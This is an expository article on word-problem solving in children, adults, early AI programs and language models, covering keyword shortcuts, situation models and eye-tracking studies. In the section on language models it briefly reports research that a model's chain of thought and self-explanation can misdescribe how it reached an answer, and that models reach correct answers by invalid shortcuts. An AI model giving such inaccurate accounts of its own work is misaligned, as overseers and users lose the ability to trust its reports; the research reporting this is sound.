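# Surface shortcuts and situation models in solving word problems, in people and in language models

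## Word problems and the two ways to solve them

A word problem is a mathematical question about a situation, written in ordinary language. Teachers in ancient Babylonia set word problems about the lengths of canals and the weights of stones, and schoolbooks still contain similar exercises. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) name natural language and a real-world setting as two typical features of the genre. The expression 5 − 3 has neither feature, and a question in words about prime numbers has only the first.

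Children often solve a calculation more easily in numerals than in a story, even when the steps are identical, and a slight change of wording can raise their success dramatically, as Bestgen (2009) notes in *Computational requirement and the misunderstanding of language inconsistent word problems*. So a good part of the difficulty lies in turning the text into a calculation. Solvers can do this in two ways. They can pick out the numbers and a keyword and calculate at once, or they can first work out what situation the text describes and calculate from that.

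Since the 1980s, psychologists and education researchers have asked what separates strong human solvers from weak ones, and whether the choice between these two routes explains the difference. Researchers now also ask whether language models depend on surface features when they solve word problems. A surface feature is a property of the text, such as a keyword, a name or the order of the numbers, that can change while the mathematical structure stays the same.

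### One situation in two wordings

Suppose that Alice has 5 apples and the question is how many apples Bob has. The text can supply the missing fact in either of two sentences:

- Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice.
- Alice has 3 more apples than Bob.

The pair comes from *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues, 2024). Both sentences describe the same situation, in which Alice has 5 apples and Bob has 5 − 3 = 2. They differ only in the relational term, a word or phrase such as "more", "less" or "times as many" that compares two quantities. "Fewer" correctly suggests subtraction, but "more" suggests addition, and a solver who follows that suggestion calculates 5 + 3 and gives Bob 8 apples.

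A problem is consistent if its relational term suggests the operation that the solution requires, and inconsistent if the term suggests the opposite operation. Consistency depends on the question as well as the sentence containing the term. A problem with the sentence "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob" would be consistent if it gave Bob's number of apples and asked for Alice's. A reversal error is the use of the opposite of the required operation. A consistency effect occurs when people make more errors on inconsistent problems than on matched consistent ones, or take longer to solve them.

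Van der Schoot, Bakker Arkema and colleagues (2009) write in *The consistency effect depends on markedness* that one-step problems like this may be too easy to mislead adults. Experimenters therefore often add a second step. In an example that Bestgen quotes, gas at Shell costs $1.12 per gallon, which is 5 cents less than at Texaco, and the question is the price of 3 gallons at Texaco. The right answer is 3 × $1.17, or $3.51. A reversal error gives 3 × $1.07, or $3.21. Because this wrong answer is predictable, researchers can usually tell a reversal error from an arithmetic mistake.

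Keywords are the best-studied surface feature, but names, objects and word order are surface features too. Replacing Alice with another name, or apples with stamps, doesn't change a problem's structure, which is the number of quantities and the relation between them. Word order can mislead even when a problem doesn't contain "more" or "less". *Strategy Profiles in Solving Algebra Word Problems* (Mo, Jiang and Li, 2026) discusses the sentence "There are six students for every professor". A solver who copies it from left to right into algebra writes 6S = P, where S is the number of students and P the number of professors. With 60 students and 10 professors, that would make 360 equal to 10. The correct equation is S = 6P. Researchers on algebra also call this a reversal error, though here the solver has reversed the relation between two variables.

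### Four levels from text to answer

Opedal and colleagues describe four levels in solving a word problem. The solver starts from the text, forms a situation model, turns it into one or more arithmetic expressions, and computes the answer. A situation model is the solver's representation of the objects, quantities and relations that the text describes. Some authors use the terms "problem model" or "mental model", which differ slightly in what they include.

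| Level | Consistent version | Inconsistent version |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice" | "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob" |
| Situation model | Alice: 5 apples; Bob: 3 below Alice | the same |
| Arithmetic expression | 5 − 3 | the same |
| Answer | 2 | the same |

The two versions differ only at the top level. Other changes affect lower levels. If Alice has 5 apples and gives 3 to Bob, and the question is how many she has left, the expression is still 5 − 3, but the situation model contains a change over time instead of a comparison. Young children find the giving problem easier. If Alice has 22 apples in the original problem, the relation between her and Bob stays the same, but the subtraction, 22 − 3, now requires borrowing from the tens column. A problem can therefore be hard for reasons at different levels, and a lower score alone is not enough to identify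 the level responsible.

The levels don't represent a fixed order of processing. Some psychological models have people finish with the text before they turn to the numbers, but Roth, Nuerk and colleagues (2025), in *Can't help processing numbers with text*, argue from eye-tracking evidence that people process both in parallel. They also treat a solver's representation as open to revision along the way. Opedal and colleagues call their scheme a simplification. For instance, it omits the representation of the text's bare propositions that some theories place before the situation model. Four levels are still enough to distinguish what a test changes from what it leaves unchanged.

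### Direct translation, situation modelling and the ground between

Direct translation is a shortcut in which the solver goes straight from numbers and keywords to an expression, without building a situation model. In *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, Hegarty, Mayer and Monk (1995) contrasted this shortcut with a strategy in which the solver models the situation and plans from the model. They proposed that unsuccessful solvers tend to use the shortcut, while successful solvers tend to use the model.

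A solver using direct translation on the consistent apple problem picks out "5", "3" and "fewer" and calculates 5 − 3, which is right, without working out who has more apples. On the inconsistent problem, the solver picks out "5", "3" and "more" and calculates 5 + 3, which is wrong.

The shortcut often works, so using it is not mere carelessness. Strohmaier and colleagues point out that it tends to succeed on standard problems, which a solver can get right by applying arithmetic to the given numbers without thinking about the real situation. It fails on problematic problems, where the obvious calculation gives an unrealistic or meaningless answer. Schools also encourage the shortcut, as teachers often tell students to look for keywords. In *How Keywords Impact Word-Problem Performance*, Hardy, Douglas and colleagues call this strategy erroneous, especially for inconsistent problems.

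The two routes are best seen as the ends of a range, and one solver can use both. Bestgen gave 101 psychology students two inconsistent problems to solve in their heads. In the easy form of one, a chemistry formulary had 32 pages, 9 fewer than the mathematics formulary, and students had to find the length of the mathematics one. The hard form described the formularies in the same words but asked for the total pages in 3 chemistry and 2 mathematics formularies. Each student got one problem in the easy form and the other in the hard form. Nineteen students misread the sentence comparing the two quantities in exactly one of their problems, and for 16 of them it was the hard one. The extra arithmetic came after the sentence they misread. Bestgen's explanation is that calculation and comprehension compete for attention, so heavier calculation pushes some people from the careful route to the superficial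 one. That seems plausible, but Bestgen inferred the route from wrong answers rather than observing it, and most students made no such error.

Other studies find that the same solver switches methods for other reasons. Van der Schoot and colleagues tested 10- to 12-year-olds, and the weaker solvers seemed able to model the situation when the relational term was "more than" but fell back on the shortcut when it was "less than". Mo and colleagues sorted 212 Chinese students by accuracy and speed on problems like the one about professors. Many of the older students apparently translated directly where that worked and switched to slower analysis where it did not, while the younger ones relied much more on direct translation throughout. Roth and colleagues allow that a person may also switch within a single problem, beginning with direct translation, noticing that something is wrong and rebuilding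 the representation. "Strong" and "weak" therefore describe how people tend to do over a set of problems, and it is hard to tell from a single answer which method either kind of solver used.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A large language model is a program that produces text after training on a great deal of it. It first splits its input into tokens, small units that are often whole short words, and treats numbers the same way as words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text, and repeats until it reaches a token that marks the end. In an example from Strohmaier and colleagues, "five" is very likely after "three plus two is", and changing "plus" to "minus" makes "one" more likely. They conclude that a model in effect translates a word problem directly into its solution and builds no situation model.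 This does not follow, because generating text token by token leaves open how the model computes the probabilities. A computation that kept track of how many apples each person has would also end in a probability for the next token.

Chain of thought is the name for the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. On the inconsistent apple problem, it might write that Alice has 3 more than Bob, so Bob has 3 fewer than Alice, so Bob has 5 − 3 = 2. The model computes each new step from the text so far, so later steps can build on earlier ones. Users can prompt for these steps with a phrase like "Let's think step by step", and developers can train models to write them unprompted. The steps often improve accuracy, but they are an unreliable record of the computation behind the answer, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They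 cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. Inside the model, researchers found something like a lookup table ("add something near 36 to something near 60") working alongside features that calculate the sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying. Similarly, a chain of thought that reads like careful modelling of Alice and Bob is weak evidence that the model solved the problem that way.

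A correct final answer is even weaker evidence of the method used. On "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice", direct translation and situation modelling both give 2, whether the solver is a child or a machine. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) checked whether models' correct answers to harder science and mathematics problems were derived in the written solution or reached by guessing, numerical search or some other invalid shortcut. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers came from such shortcuts. The share rose sharply with difficulty, from 2.2% on common mathematics problems to 28.3% on Olympiad problems. School word problems are much closer to the easy end of that range, so the large figures should not be applied to them.

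*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a much lower count, with only 2 of 237 written solutions reaching a correct answer without a valid argument for it. The two studies probably disagree less than they appear to, because they count different things. Ren and colleagues count a numerical search as a shortcut if the problem was meant to test a derivation, even when every step of the search is sound. The lower count includes only solutions whose supporting argument failed.

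Neither method would reveal direct translation on a consistent word problem, because both judge what the model wrote, and "5 − 3 = 2" is a valid solution whichever route the model took. To tell the routes apart, researchers need either a problem on which they lead to different answers, such as one where Alice has 3 more apples than Bob, or a way to examine the model's computation.

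## How direct translation and situation modelling work, step by step

Direct translation and situation modelling give different answers to a butter problem like those Hegarty and colleagues used. Butter costs 65 cents a stick at one shop, 2 cents less than at a second shop, and the question is what 4 sticks cost at the second shop. The right answer is 268 cents, but direct translation gives 252 cents.

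### The keyword procedure

As a procedure, direct translation has four steps:

1. Select the numbers: 65, 2 and 4.
2. Find the keyword: "less".
3. Map the keyword to an operation: subtraction.
4. Calculate: 65 − 2 = 63, then 63 × 4 = 252.

The shortcut multiplies because of a second cue, a price per stick followed by a question about several sticks, and this step is correct. Its only error is subtracting 2 cents instead of adding them, which makes each stick 4 cents too cheap and the total 16 cents too low.

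The third step requires a list that pairs words with operations. A teaching presentation by Powell contains one, with "altogether" under addition, "remain" under subtraction, "twice" under multiplication and "shared" under division. It also has "more" under addition and "more than" under subtraction, although "more than" can indicate either operation. Even with a better list, "less" suggests subtraction without settling which number to subtract from which, so the solver has to rely on a habit, such as taking the smaller from the larger, and never needs to know which shop is cheaper.

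### STUDENT, a program that turned sentences into equations

A computer can follow a more careful procedure that also works from the words alone. Bobrow (1964), in *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, described STUDENT, a program that matched sentences against patterns to solve school algebra problems typed in a restricted form of English. Norvig (1991), in *Code from Paradigms of AI Programming*, re-created the method. In one small example from that version, the input is "If z is 3, what is twice z". One rule splits any sentence of the form "if …, …" into two parts. A second rule turns "is" into an equals sign, and a third turns "twice" into "2 ×". The result is two equations, z = 3 and what = 2 × z.

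One of Bobrow's own problems is longer. The number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of 20 percent of the number of advertisements he runs, and he runs 45. How many customers does he get? STUDENT proceeded as follows:

1. It replaced some phrases with standard ones, such as "twice" with "2 times".
2. It tagged the words that had a job to do, marking "of" and "times" as operators and "what" as a question word.
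3. It split the text into short sentences, each with one statement or question.
4. It turned each short sentence into an equation. Whatever was left between the operators and numbers became the name of a variable.
5. It solved the equations. Twenty percent of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and twice 81 is 162.

STUDENT treated "number of customers Tom gets" as one long variable name and had no representation of Tom or of a customer. Names that differed by a single word were different variables. When the equations were not enough to solve the problem, the program searched a store of general facts, such as the number of inches in a foot, and treated certain similar names as the same variable as a guess. It reported any such guess to the user.

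Charniak (1968), in *CARPS, a Program Which Solves Calculus Word Problems*, showed how badly the guessing could fail. In one of Bobrow's problems, a car travels 15 miles per gallon, Boston and New York are 250 miles apart, and the question is how much gas a trip between them takes. STUDENT answered 16.66 gallons. Charniak pointed out that it would give the same answer if the question were about a trip between Paris and Peking, because the stored equation links "distance" to "number of gallons of gas used", and the program would match these to any longer phrases that contained them.

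STUDENT was not a mechanical version of the keyword shortcut, as another problem it solved shows. A radio costs $69.70, which is 15 percent less than the marked price, and the task is to find the marked price. This is an inconsistent problem, and someone following the keyword "less" would take 15 percent off $69.70 and get about $59. STUDENT formed the equation 69.70 = 0.85 × marked price, solved it and printed 82 dollars. Treating the butter problem the same way gives 65 = x − 2, so x is 67 and 4 sticks cost 268 cents.

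Unlike the keyword shortcut, STUDENT used "less than" to write down a relation, and the algebra then determined the operation. Psychologists have called both procedures "direct translation", but only the keyword shortcut leads to the wrong answer, 252. STUDENT's method is better called sentence-by-sentence translation. A solver using it can get an inconsistent problem right without knowing anything about shops or butter.

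Bobrow suggested that STUDENT might predict how people behave on algebra problems, and thought this worth testing. Paige and Simon (1966) compared such a program with people, using some problems that described impossible situations. In one, somebody saws a board into two pieces. The first is two-thirds as long as the whole board, and the second is 4 feet longer than the first. If L is the length of the board, the words translate into L = ⅔L + (⅔L + 4), and the solution is −12 feet. The algebra is correct, but no such board can exist, because the first piece leaves only a third of the board for the second, which is supposed to be longer.

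Some people wrote the literal equation, as a program like STUDENT would. Others noticed the contradiction. A third group, apparently without noticing it, wrote an equation for a board that could exist, with the second piece 4 feet *shorter*. That equation contradicts the text, so it can hardly have come from translating the words, but it makes sense if these people imagined a board and wrote an equation for it. Their mistake is better evidence of a situation model than a correct answer to an ordinary problem would be.

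### Building a situation model out of sets

Charniak also criticized STUDENT for storing only equations. The sentence "A ship is traveling east" gives no equation, but a solver may need the information later. Charniak's own program, CARPS, therefore kept a separate record for each object. A ship's record, for example, included its position and velocity.

The psychologists Walter Kintsch and James Greeno proposed something similar for people in 1985. Kintsch gave an early statement of the theory in *Comprehending Word Arithmetic Problems*. In *Understanding and solving arithmetic word problems*, Fletcher (1985) turned it into WORDPRO, a program that simulates third-grade children. In one of their simplest problems, Joe had 3 marbles, then Tom gave him 5 marbles, and the question is how many Joe has now.

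The solver first breaks the text into propositions, which are minimal statements such as "Joe has something" and "the something is 3 marbles". For each quantity, the solver then creates a set, which is a record with slots for the kind of object, the number, and whatever distinguishes this set from others, such as the owner and the time. The first sentence gives a set of 3 marbles, with Joe as the owner and the past as the time.

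The verb "gave" in the second sentence calls up a transfer schema, a ready-made frame that relates a start set, a transferred set and a result set. Joe's 3 marbles become the start set, and Tom's gift of 5 becomes the transferred set. WORDPRO then posts a request for the missing result set. The third sentence satisfies this request by supplying the set of marbles that Joe owns now, with its number marked as the goal. Completing the schema triggers the calculation, in which WORDPRO puts 3 imaginary blocks and then 5 more into its short-term memory and counts 8.

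Two other schemas cover the remaining problems. A combine schema, which Kintsch and Fletcher call "superset", relates a whole to its two parts. For example, Joe has 3 marbles, Tom has 5, and the question is how many they have altogether. A compare schema relates a larger set, a smaller set and the difference between them. With these three schemas, WORDPRO solved all 14 types of one-step addition and subtraction problem that Fletcher designed it for.

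In this theory, the operation depends on which slot is empty. Suppose Ed had some fish, Alan gave him 8, and now he has 13. "Gave him" suggests addition, but the unknown is the start set. WORDPRO converts the transfer schema into a combine schema, with 13 as the whole and 8 as one part, so the other part must be 5. The theory also explains how a solver can ignore useless information. If the text mentions that Tom has blue marbles, the colour enters the organised set of propositions that Kintsch calls the textbase, but it does not affect the representation used for the calculation.

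In Hegarty, Mayer and Monk's account, the two routes split after this text base. On the butter problem, both kinds of solver start with propositions about butter, two shops and some prices. A solver who builds a model turns these into objects: a stick at the first shop for 65 cents, and a stick at the second shop whose price is unknown but 2 cents higher. The second stick therefore costs 67 cents, and 4 of them cost 268 cents. A solver who takes the shortcut reduces the text base to "65", "2", "less" and "4", and so loses the information about which shop is cheaper. If this is right, the two groups should look at different words and remember different things. Hegarty and colleagues set out to test both predictions.

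WORDPRO is less useful for explaining why the word "less" misleads people, because it starts from propositions that a researcher has already written out and so does not model reading. Fletcher also intended its step counts to predict which problems people find hard, but consistent and inconsistent comparison problems each take 13 rules and one schema conversion, so the counts, taken at face value, predict no consistency effect.

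Van der Schoot and colleagues describe an explanation that fills this gap. People prefer a relational sentence that starts from the unknown quantity, as in "At the second shop, butter costs 2 cents more than at the first". The butter problem starts from the known price instead, so the solver has to turn the sentence around, which weaker solvers find hard. On this account, a person could answer 252 even while trying to model the situation.

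Researchers also disagree about how much of the situation a situation model contains. Kintsch's sets include little beyond objects, owners, numbers and times. *Semantic congruence in arithmetic* (2023) cites an experiment by Hudson in which kindergarteners who heard about 5 birds and 3 worms found "How many more birds than worms are there?" considerably harder than "How many birds won't get a worm?", although 5 − 3 answers both. The second question prompts a child to imagine handing out the worms, and it is hard to see why that would help if the child's representation contained only two sets and a difference.

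Some researchers therefore reject a separate mathematical schema and propose one flexible representation that the solver gradually reduces to a calculation. Strohmaier, Schons and colleagues tested 50 undergraduates in *The relation between text comprehension and computation in mathematical word-problem solving*. They concluded that the results fit a single shared representation, with comprehension coming mostly before computation. Under either account, the solver reaches 268 on the butter problem.

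### Students and professors

Educated adults also make reversal errors when they only have to write an equation. For example, some translate "There are six times as many students as professors" as 6S = P instead of S = 6P. Researchers have debated since the early 1980s whether word order or a deeper misconception causes these errors.

In *An eye for relations*, Chesney, McNeil and colleagues (2013) favour an explanation based on word order, in which people write an equation that mirrors the sentence. This habit works on simple statements, such as "Billy has five apples and gets three more", which becomes 5 + 3 in the same order. Because the habit has worked before, it can lead people to write a wrong equation even if they hold no false belief about algebra.

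The rival explanation is that students treat the letters as labels for people, when they should stand for numbers. John Clement found that some students knew there were more students than professors and still wrote 6S = P. They seemed to use the equation as a picture, with a group of six students on one side and their professor on the other, so that S was a label for students, much as "m" is a label for metres.

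Word order probably doesn't fully explain the reversal error. MacGregor and Stacey (1993) gave students sentences that they could have copied correctly from left to right, and some students still reversed them. Ehrlich, Soloway and Abbott report in *Styles of Thinking* that more college students solve algebra word problems correctly when they write a computer program than when they write an equation. A line of a program is an instruction to compute a number, so it discourages treating S as a label. Writing a program might also make people more careful, so this result is weaker support. The two explanations are compatible, and different people may write 6S = P for different reasons.

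Clement's students did have a situation model, which matters for telling the routes apart. They went wrong in the step from the model to the expression. STUDENT had no situation model and did not represent who owned more fish, but it avoided the reversal because Bobrow had written a good rule for sentences like "Tom has twice as many fish as Mary has guppies". The rule rearranged the words into "the number of fish Tom has is twice the number of guppies Mary has". Given that Mary has 3 guppies, STUDENT correctly answered 6.

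### Why the shortcut survives

To solve the butter problem by direct translation, the solver has to remember only three numbers and a word. Building a situation model also requires keeping track of two shops, two prices and the relation between them. Van der Schoot and colleagues note that direct translation makes minimal demands on working memory, and suggest that this may partly explain why people with less working memory resort to it.

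Direct translation gives the right answer most of the time, at least in school. *Teaching the Solution of Arithmetic Story Problems as a True Problem-Solving Task* (Lindvall, 1982) complains about children who solve a whole series of stories by mechanically applying the one operation they are studying. A white paper from the publisher Scholastic describes the textbook pattern behind this, in which a chapter teaches a calculation and the word problems that follow all require it. A child on the subtraction chapter doesn't even need a keyword to know to subtract. Scholastic sells teaching materials, so it isn't a neutral source on the flaws of textbooks, but its description agrees with Lindvall's.

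Repeated success then makes the habit hard to drop. Chesney and colleagues compare it with a classic experiment by Luchins, in which people measured out water using jars of fixed sizes. After several problems that needed a long method, they kept using it where a short one would do. To get 20 quarts from jars holding 23, 49 and 3 quarts, they would calculate 49 − 3 − 3 − 23, although they were capable of the simpler 23 − 3. Someone who uses the keyword shortcut may likewise be able to model the situation but have had little reason to do it.

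### What each route predicts

The table changes the butter problem in the ways researchers most often change word problems, to show where the routes lead to different answers. It includes sentence-by-sentence translation because that is easy to mistake for a situation model.

| Change | Direct translation | Sentence-by-sentence translation | Situation modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword reversed, from "the second shop charges 2 cents more" to "the first shop charges 2 cents less" | 268 becomes 252 | 268 both times | 268 both times |
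| Irrelevant number added: the first shop opened 12 years ago | Likely to use the 12 | Forms an equation that it never needs | Leaves the 12 out |
| Senseless question: how old is the shopkeeper? | Calculates something | Finds no solution | Can notice that nothing in the text bears on the age |
| Different shops, goods or numbers | Same method | Same method | Same method |

Reversing the keyword is the sharpest of these tests because direct translation predicts one particular wrong answer. But a solver who gives 252 may have built a model and got it backwards, thinking the second shop was cheaper. In *The role of understanding in solving word problems*, Cummins, Kintsch and colleagues (1988) found that many of children's wrong answers were correct solutions to a problem they had misunderstood. One way to check for a backwards model is to ask the solver afterwards which shop is cheaper. Someone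 with a backwards model should confidently name the second shop, while someone who never built a model would probably have to reread the text. An answer of 268 is good evidence against the keyword shortcut on that problem, though STUDENT's method would also produce it.

Direct translation gives a less exact prediction when a problem includes an irrelevant number. "Select the numbers" includes no rule for leaving one out, so direct translation should tend to use all of them, but the wrong answer depends on where the extra number goes. A solver could also avoid the error by using only the numbers closest to the keyword. In a situation model, the 12 is the age of a shop and has no connection to the price of butter. STUDENT could also handle irrelevant information. Bobrow reports that an unneeded equation about feet and inches did not sidetrack it. The added statement must really be irrelevant.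 If the second shop charges 5 cents for a bag, a solver who adds 5 cents to the bill may have modelled the situation correctly, even if the test marks the answer wrong.

Senseless questions come closest to testing whether a solver models the situation. A solver that uses only numbers and keywords has no grounds for refusing them, and pupils do often calculate an answer. STUDENT falls between such a solver and one that models the situation. It would have asked for more information about the shopkeeper's age, since no equation contained it. But it could not have rejected a board of −12 feet or New York's mileage on a trip to Peking, because that requires some knowledge of boards and cities. A person may also notice the problem and answer anyway, because a teacher or an experimenter seems to want a number. Calculating an answer is therefore weaker evidence that someone used the shortcut than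 objecting is that they used a situation model.

Changing the names and numbers in a problem doesn't show which route a solver is using. If the butter becomes candles and 65 becomes 85, direct translation still subtracts, and a situation model still represents the second shop as more expensive. Harder arithmetic can lower accuracy on either route. If accuracy falls when only the names change, neither route explains the drop, and the solver was more likely relying on something else, such as memory of a similar problem.

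## Experiments on weaker and stronger human solvers

Psychologists have tested whether weaker and stronger solvers differ in what they look at and remember, mostly with two-step comparison problems like the one about butter. The earliest experiments measured only errors.

### Lewis and Mayer's preferred sentence

Lewis and Mayer (1987), in *Students' Miscomprehension of Relational Statements in Arithmetic Word Problems*, found that university students made more reversal errors on inconsistent problems than on consistent ones. They attributed this to people's preference for relational sentences that start from the unknown quantity. In a problem that van der Schoot and colleagues later gave to children, a bottle of wine costs 7 euros at Aldi, and the question is what 4 bottles cost at Boni, another shop. The middle sentence of one consistent version has the preferred form, starting from Boni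 and giving the price there as 2 euros higher than at Aldi. The inconsistent version has "This is 2 euro more than at Boni" instead.

To restore the preferred form, the solver has to make Boni the subject of the sentence and change "more" to "less". A solver who makes only the first change concludes that wine costs 2 euros more at Boni, calculates 7 + 2 = 9 and answers 36 euros. The right answer is 4 × 5, or 20 euros. Someone who followed the word "more" without thinking about the shops would also answer 36. Lewis and Mayer's error counts therefore fit direct translation and a failed attempt to represent the relation equally well.

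Studies in which people retold the problems provide better evidence for the restoring step. Verschaffel (1994), working with primary school children, and Pape (2003) both found that successful solvers tend to retell inconsistent problems in the preferred order. For example, a child who reads that Aldi charges 2 euros more than Boni and retells it as Boni charging 2 euros less than Aldi has replaced the keyword with its opposite. Someone who had kept only the numbers and the keyword would be unlikely to do this.

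Lewis and Mayer also found that solvers found inconsistent problems especially hard when the relational term was "less than". Linguists call "less" the marked word in the pair "more" and "less", just as "short" is the marked word in "tall" and "short". The unmarked word also has a neutral use. "How tall is he?" doesn't imply that he is tall, whereas "How short is he?" implies that he is short. People recall marked words less accurately and take longer to name them, which suggests that people store these words in a more complex form. Lewis and Mayer proposed that this complexity makes solvers more reluctant to reverse a "less than" sentence.

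### Where people look and what they remember

An eye tracker records which words a person looks at and for how long. Researchers usually assume that people are thinking about whatever they are looking at, and that longer looks mean more processing. They pay special attention to regressions, in which the eyes return to a word, because a solver normally has to read a problem before starting to solve it.

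Hegarty, Mayer and Green (1992) recorded undergraduates' eye movements on two-step problems. The students took longer on inconsistent problems, and they spent the extra time going back to the text after the first reading. That timing is consistent with Lewis and Mayer's explanation. The question comes last, so a solver may not know which price the problem asks for until the end of the first reading. Accurate students also took longer when the relational term was "less than" than when it was "more than", so even they seem to have found the marked term harder.

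In their 1995 study, Hegarty, Mayer and Monk compared two groups of undergraduates as they planned solutions. The successful solvers made no errors on the inconsistent problems, and the unsuccessful solvers made some. The unsuccessful solvers looked back more often at the numbers and the relational terms. The successful solvers spread their attention more evenly and also looked back at the names of the things compared, such as the two shops.

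The sh

op names matter because nothing else in the problem shows which shop charges more. The butter problem and its consistent counterpart, in which the second shop is cheaper, contain the same numbers and the word "less", so a solver who reread only these couldn't tell the two problems apart. We would expect a solver who is working out which shop charges more to look back at the names.

The second experiment tested memory for the problems. A solver who built a situation model should tend to make mistakes that change the wording but keep the relation, such as recalling from the sentence about butter that the second shop charged 2 cents more. A solver who reduced the text to numbers and keywords should tend to recall that the second shop charged 2 cents less, which keeps the keyword but reverses the relation. Consistent with this, successful solvers remembered the meaning better, while unsuccessful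 solvers more often remembered the wording but got the relation wrong.

The memory results are stronger evidence than the eye movements, because a person can look at a shop's name without taking in its prices. But someone whose model reversed the relation would also remember it wrongly. The results therefore support the claim that unsuccessful solvers often lack a correct model, but it is harder to say whether they built a wrong one or none.

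### Why difficulty matters

Verschaffel, De Corte and Pauwels (1992) tested Lewis and Mayer's hypothesis by tracking eye movements. They at first found no support for it in adults solving one-step problems, in which the answer is the second quantity. The predicted effect appeared when they gave comparison problems to third graders. They concluded that inconsistent wording causes trouble only when a problem is hard enough for the person solving it.

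That conclusion fits Lewis and Mayer's results, since their university students also had a second step to solve. It also fits Bestgen's experiment with the formularies, in which more students misread a sentence when the problem required more arithmetic. Most adults can probably restate "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob" as "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice" with little effort, and that effort becomes noticeable only when something else demands their attention.

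A missing consistency effect is therefore weak evidence about how somebody solved a problem. An adult who solves ten easy inconsistent problems correctly may start making reversal errors when the numbers are harder to work with. Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. The same one-step problem is much harder for a third grader than for an undergraduate, so a difference in their errors need not reflect a difference in their habits.

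The studies also disagree somewhat about when the difficulty starts. Hegarty, Mayer and Green placed it after the first reading, but in their eye-tracking study, Strohmaier and colleagues note that Verschaffel's team also found effects of consistency on the first phase, before solvers had reached the question.

### "More than" and "less than" in primary school

Van der Schoot and colleagues studied the two difficulties together in Dutch children aged 10 to 12. Sixty children solved eight two-step problems each, and the researchers compared the 20 who made the fewest errors with the 20 who made the most. Each child solved two problems of every kind in the table below. The first step required addition or subtraction in one, and multiplication or division in the other, which used "times more than" or "times less than". The times in the table are averages for looking back at a type of key information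 (numbers, relational terms or names).

| | "More than", consistent | "More than", inconsistent | "Less than", consistent | "Less than", inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger group, wrong answers | 2.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 20% |
| Weaker group, wrong answers | 62.5% | 65% | 55% | 97.5% |
| Stronger group, looking back | 1.2 s | 1.4 s | 1.1 s | 1.7 s |
| Weaker group, looking back | 1.9 s | 2.9 s | 2.0 s | 2.3 s |

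With "less than", inconsistent wording raised the weaker group's error rate from 55% to 97.5%, or 39 wrong answers out of 40. With "more than", it made almost no difference to their errors. Yet inconsistent wording added about a second to the time they spent looking back when the term was "more than", and only about a quarter of a second when it was "less than".

The researchers took this as a sign that weaker solvers can build a situation model, and do so when the wording isn't too hard. They thought the children spent the extra second turning the "more than" sentence around. When the wording was "less than", the children simply subtracted without going back to the text. This explanation is attractive because it accounts for both the errors and the eye movements.

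The high error rates on consistent problems are hard to reconcile with this explanation, though. A child who follows the keyword and calculates correctly gets every consistent problem right, but the weaker group got more than half of them wrong. Something besides the shortcut was causing errors, perhaps trouble with the arithmetic or with phrases like "times less than". And if the children were modelling the situation in the "more than" problems, they weren't doing it well, because they still got 65% of the inconsistent ones wrong. Children who were guessing would also do about equally badly on both versions. The extra second shows that they noticed a difference between the versions, but not that they understood it.

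The required operation is a smaller confound. An inconsistent problem with "less than" always requires addition or multiplication, and one with "more than" always requires subtraction or division, so experimenters cannot vary the wording while holding the operation fixed. But addition and multiplication are easier, and the children did worst on the problems that required them. If the operation affected performance, it probably made the effect of the wording look smaller than it was.

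The study also did not reproduce the difference that Hegarty, Mayer and Monk had found in where stronger and weaker solvers look. The weaker children looked back at the names for longer than the stronger ones did, but they looked back at everything for longer, and both groups divided their time in nearly the same proportions. Averaged over the four kinds of problem, each group spent about half as long on the names as on a typical number or relational term. If neglecting the names is the mark of direct translation, the weaker children did not show it.

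### People process numbers they don't need

More recent work gives further reason to be cautious about what a look at a number means. Roth and colleagues gave 63 adults a mixture of solvable and unsolvable problems and asked them to say which had no solution. In one solvable problem, Max has 59 marbles, 25 more than Leon, and the question is how many Leon has. In an unsolvable problem with the same story, Max has 72 marbles, 26 fewer than Leon, and the question is how many he *gives* to Leon. The reader can reject this question without considering the numbers.

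The researchers varied the difficulty of the useless calculation. Adding 72 and 26 is easy, while adding 67 and 26 requires carrying. If people finish understanding the text before they turn to the numbers, that difficulty shouldn't affect anyone who correctly rejects the question. The analysis therefore included only correct responses, leaving out the 35% of unsolvable problems and 12% of solvable ones that people got wrong.

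On unsolvable problems that seemed to call for subtraction, people took about 12.3 seconds when the numbers were easy and 14.1 seconds when the subtraction would have required borrowing. Many of them seem to have started working with the numbers before they realised that there was nothing to calculate.

The eye movements are harder to interpret. When an unsolvable problem seemed to call for addition, people looked at the numbers for about 1.6 seconds if the sum was easy but only 1.0 second if it required carrying. For subtraction, they looked for 1.2 seconds on easy problems and 1.3 seconds on hard ones. Roth and colleagues suggest that people start an easy addition immediately, perhaps by direct translation, and give up sooner on a hard one. They say they have no convincing explanation for why subtraction differs. The easy and hard versions also came from different stories, which could explain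 part of the gap, although the researchers matched the problems for length and word frequency and consider this very unlikely.

Despite these open questions, the experiment undermines a simple reading of the earlier eye-tracking results. These people knew that the problem had no solution, so they must have understood the situation well enough to see that nobody gave anyone marbles. Their attention to the numbers still varied with a calculation they never needed. A solver can evidently be drawn to the numbers and build a good situation model at the same time.

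Strohmaier and colleagues looked for early number processing in a different way and didn't find it. They analysed 746 solutions from 47 students, most of them training to be mathematics teachers. The problems covered percentages, exponential growth, combinatorics and probability. Each had versions with easier or harder numbers (20% of 500 euros or 15% of 400 euros, for example) and with easier or harder language. The researchers split each solution at the point where the student had read the whole problem once.

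Harder numbers had no detectable effect on how long students looked at the numbers during the first reading, but they added almost 7 seconds afterwards. Rare words and complicated sentences lengthened the first reading of the story but didn't affect the later phase. So these students seem to have understood the text before calculating.

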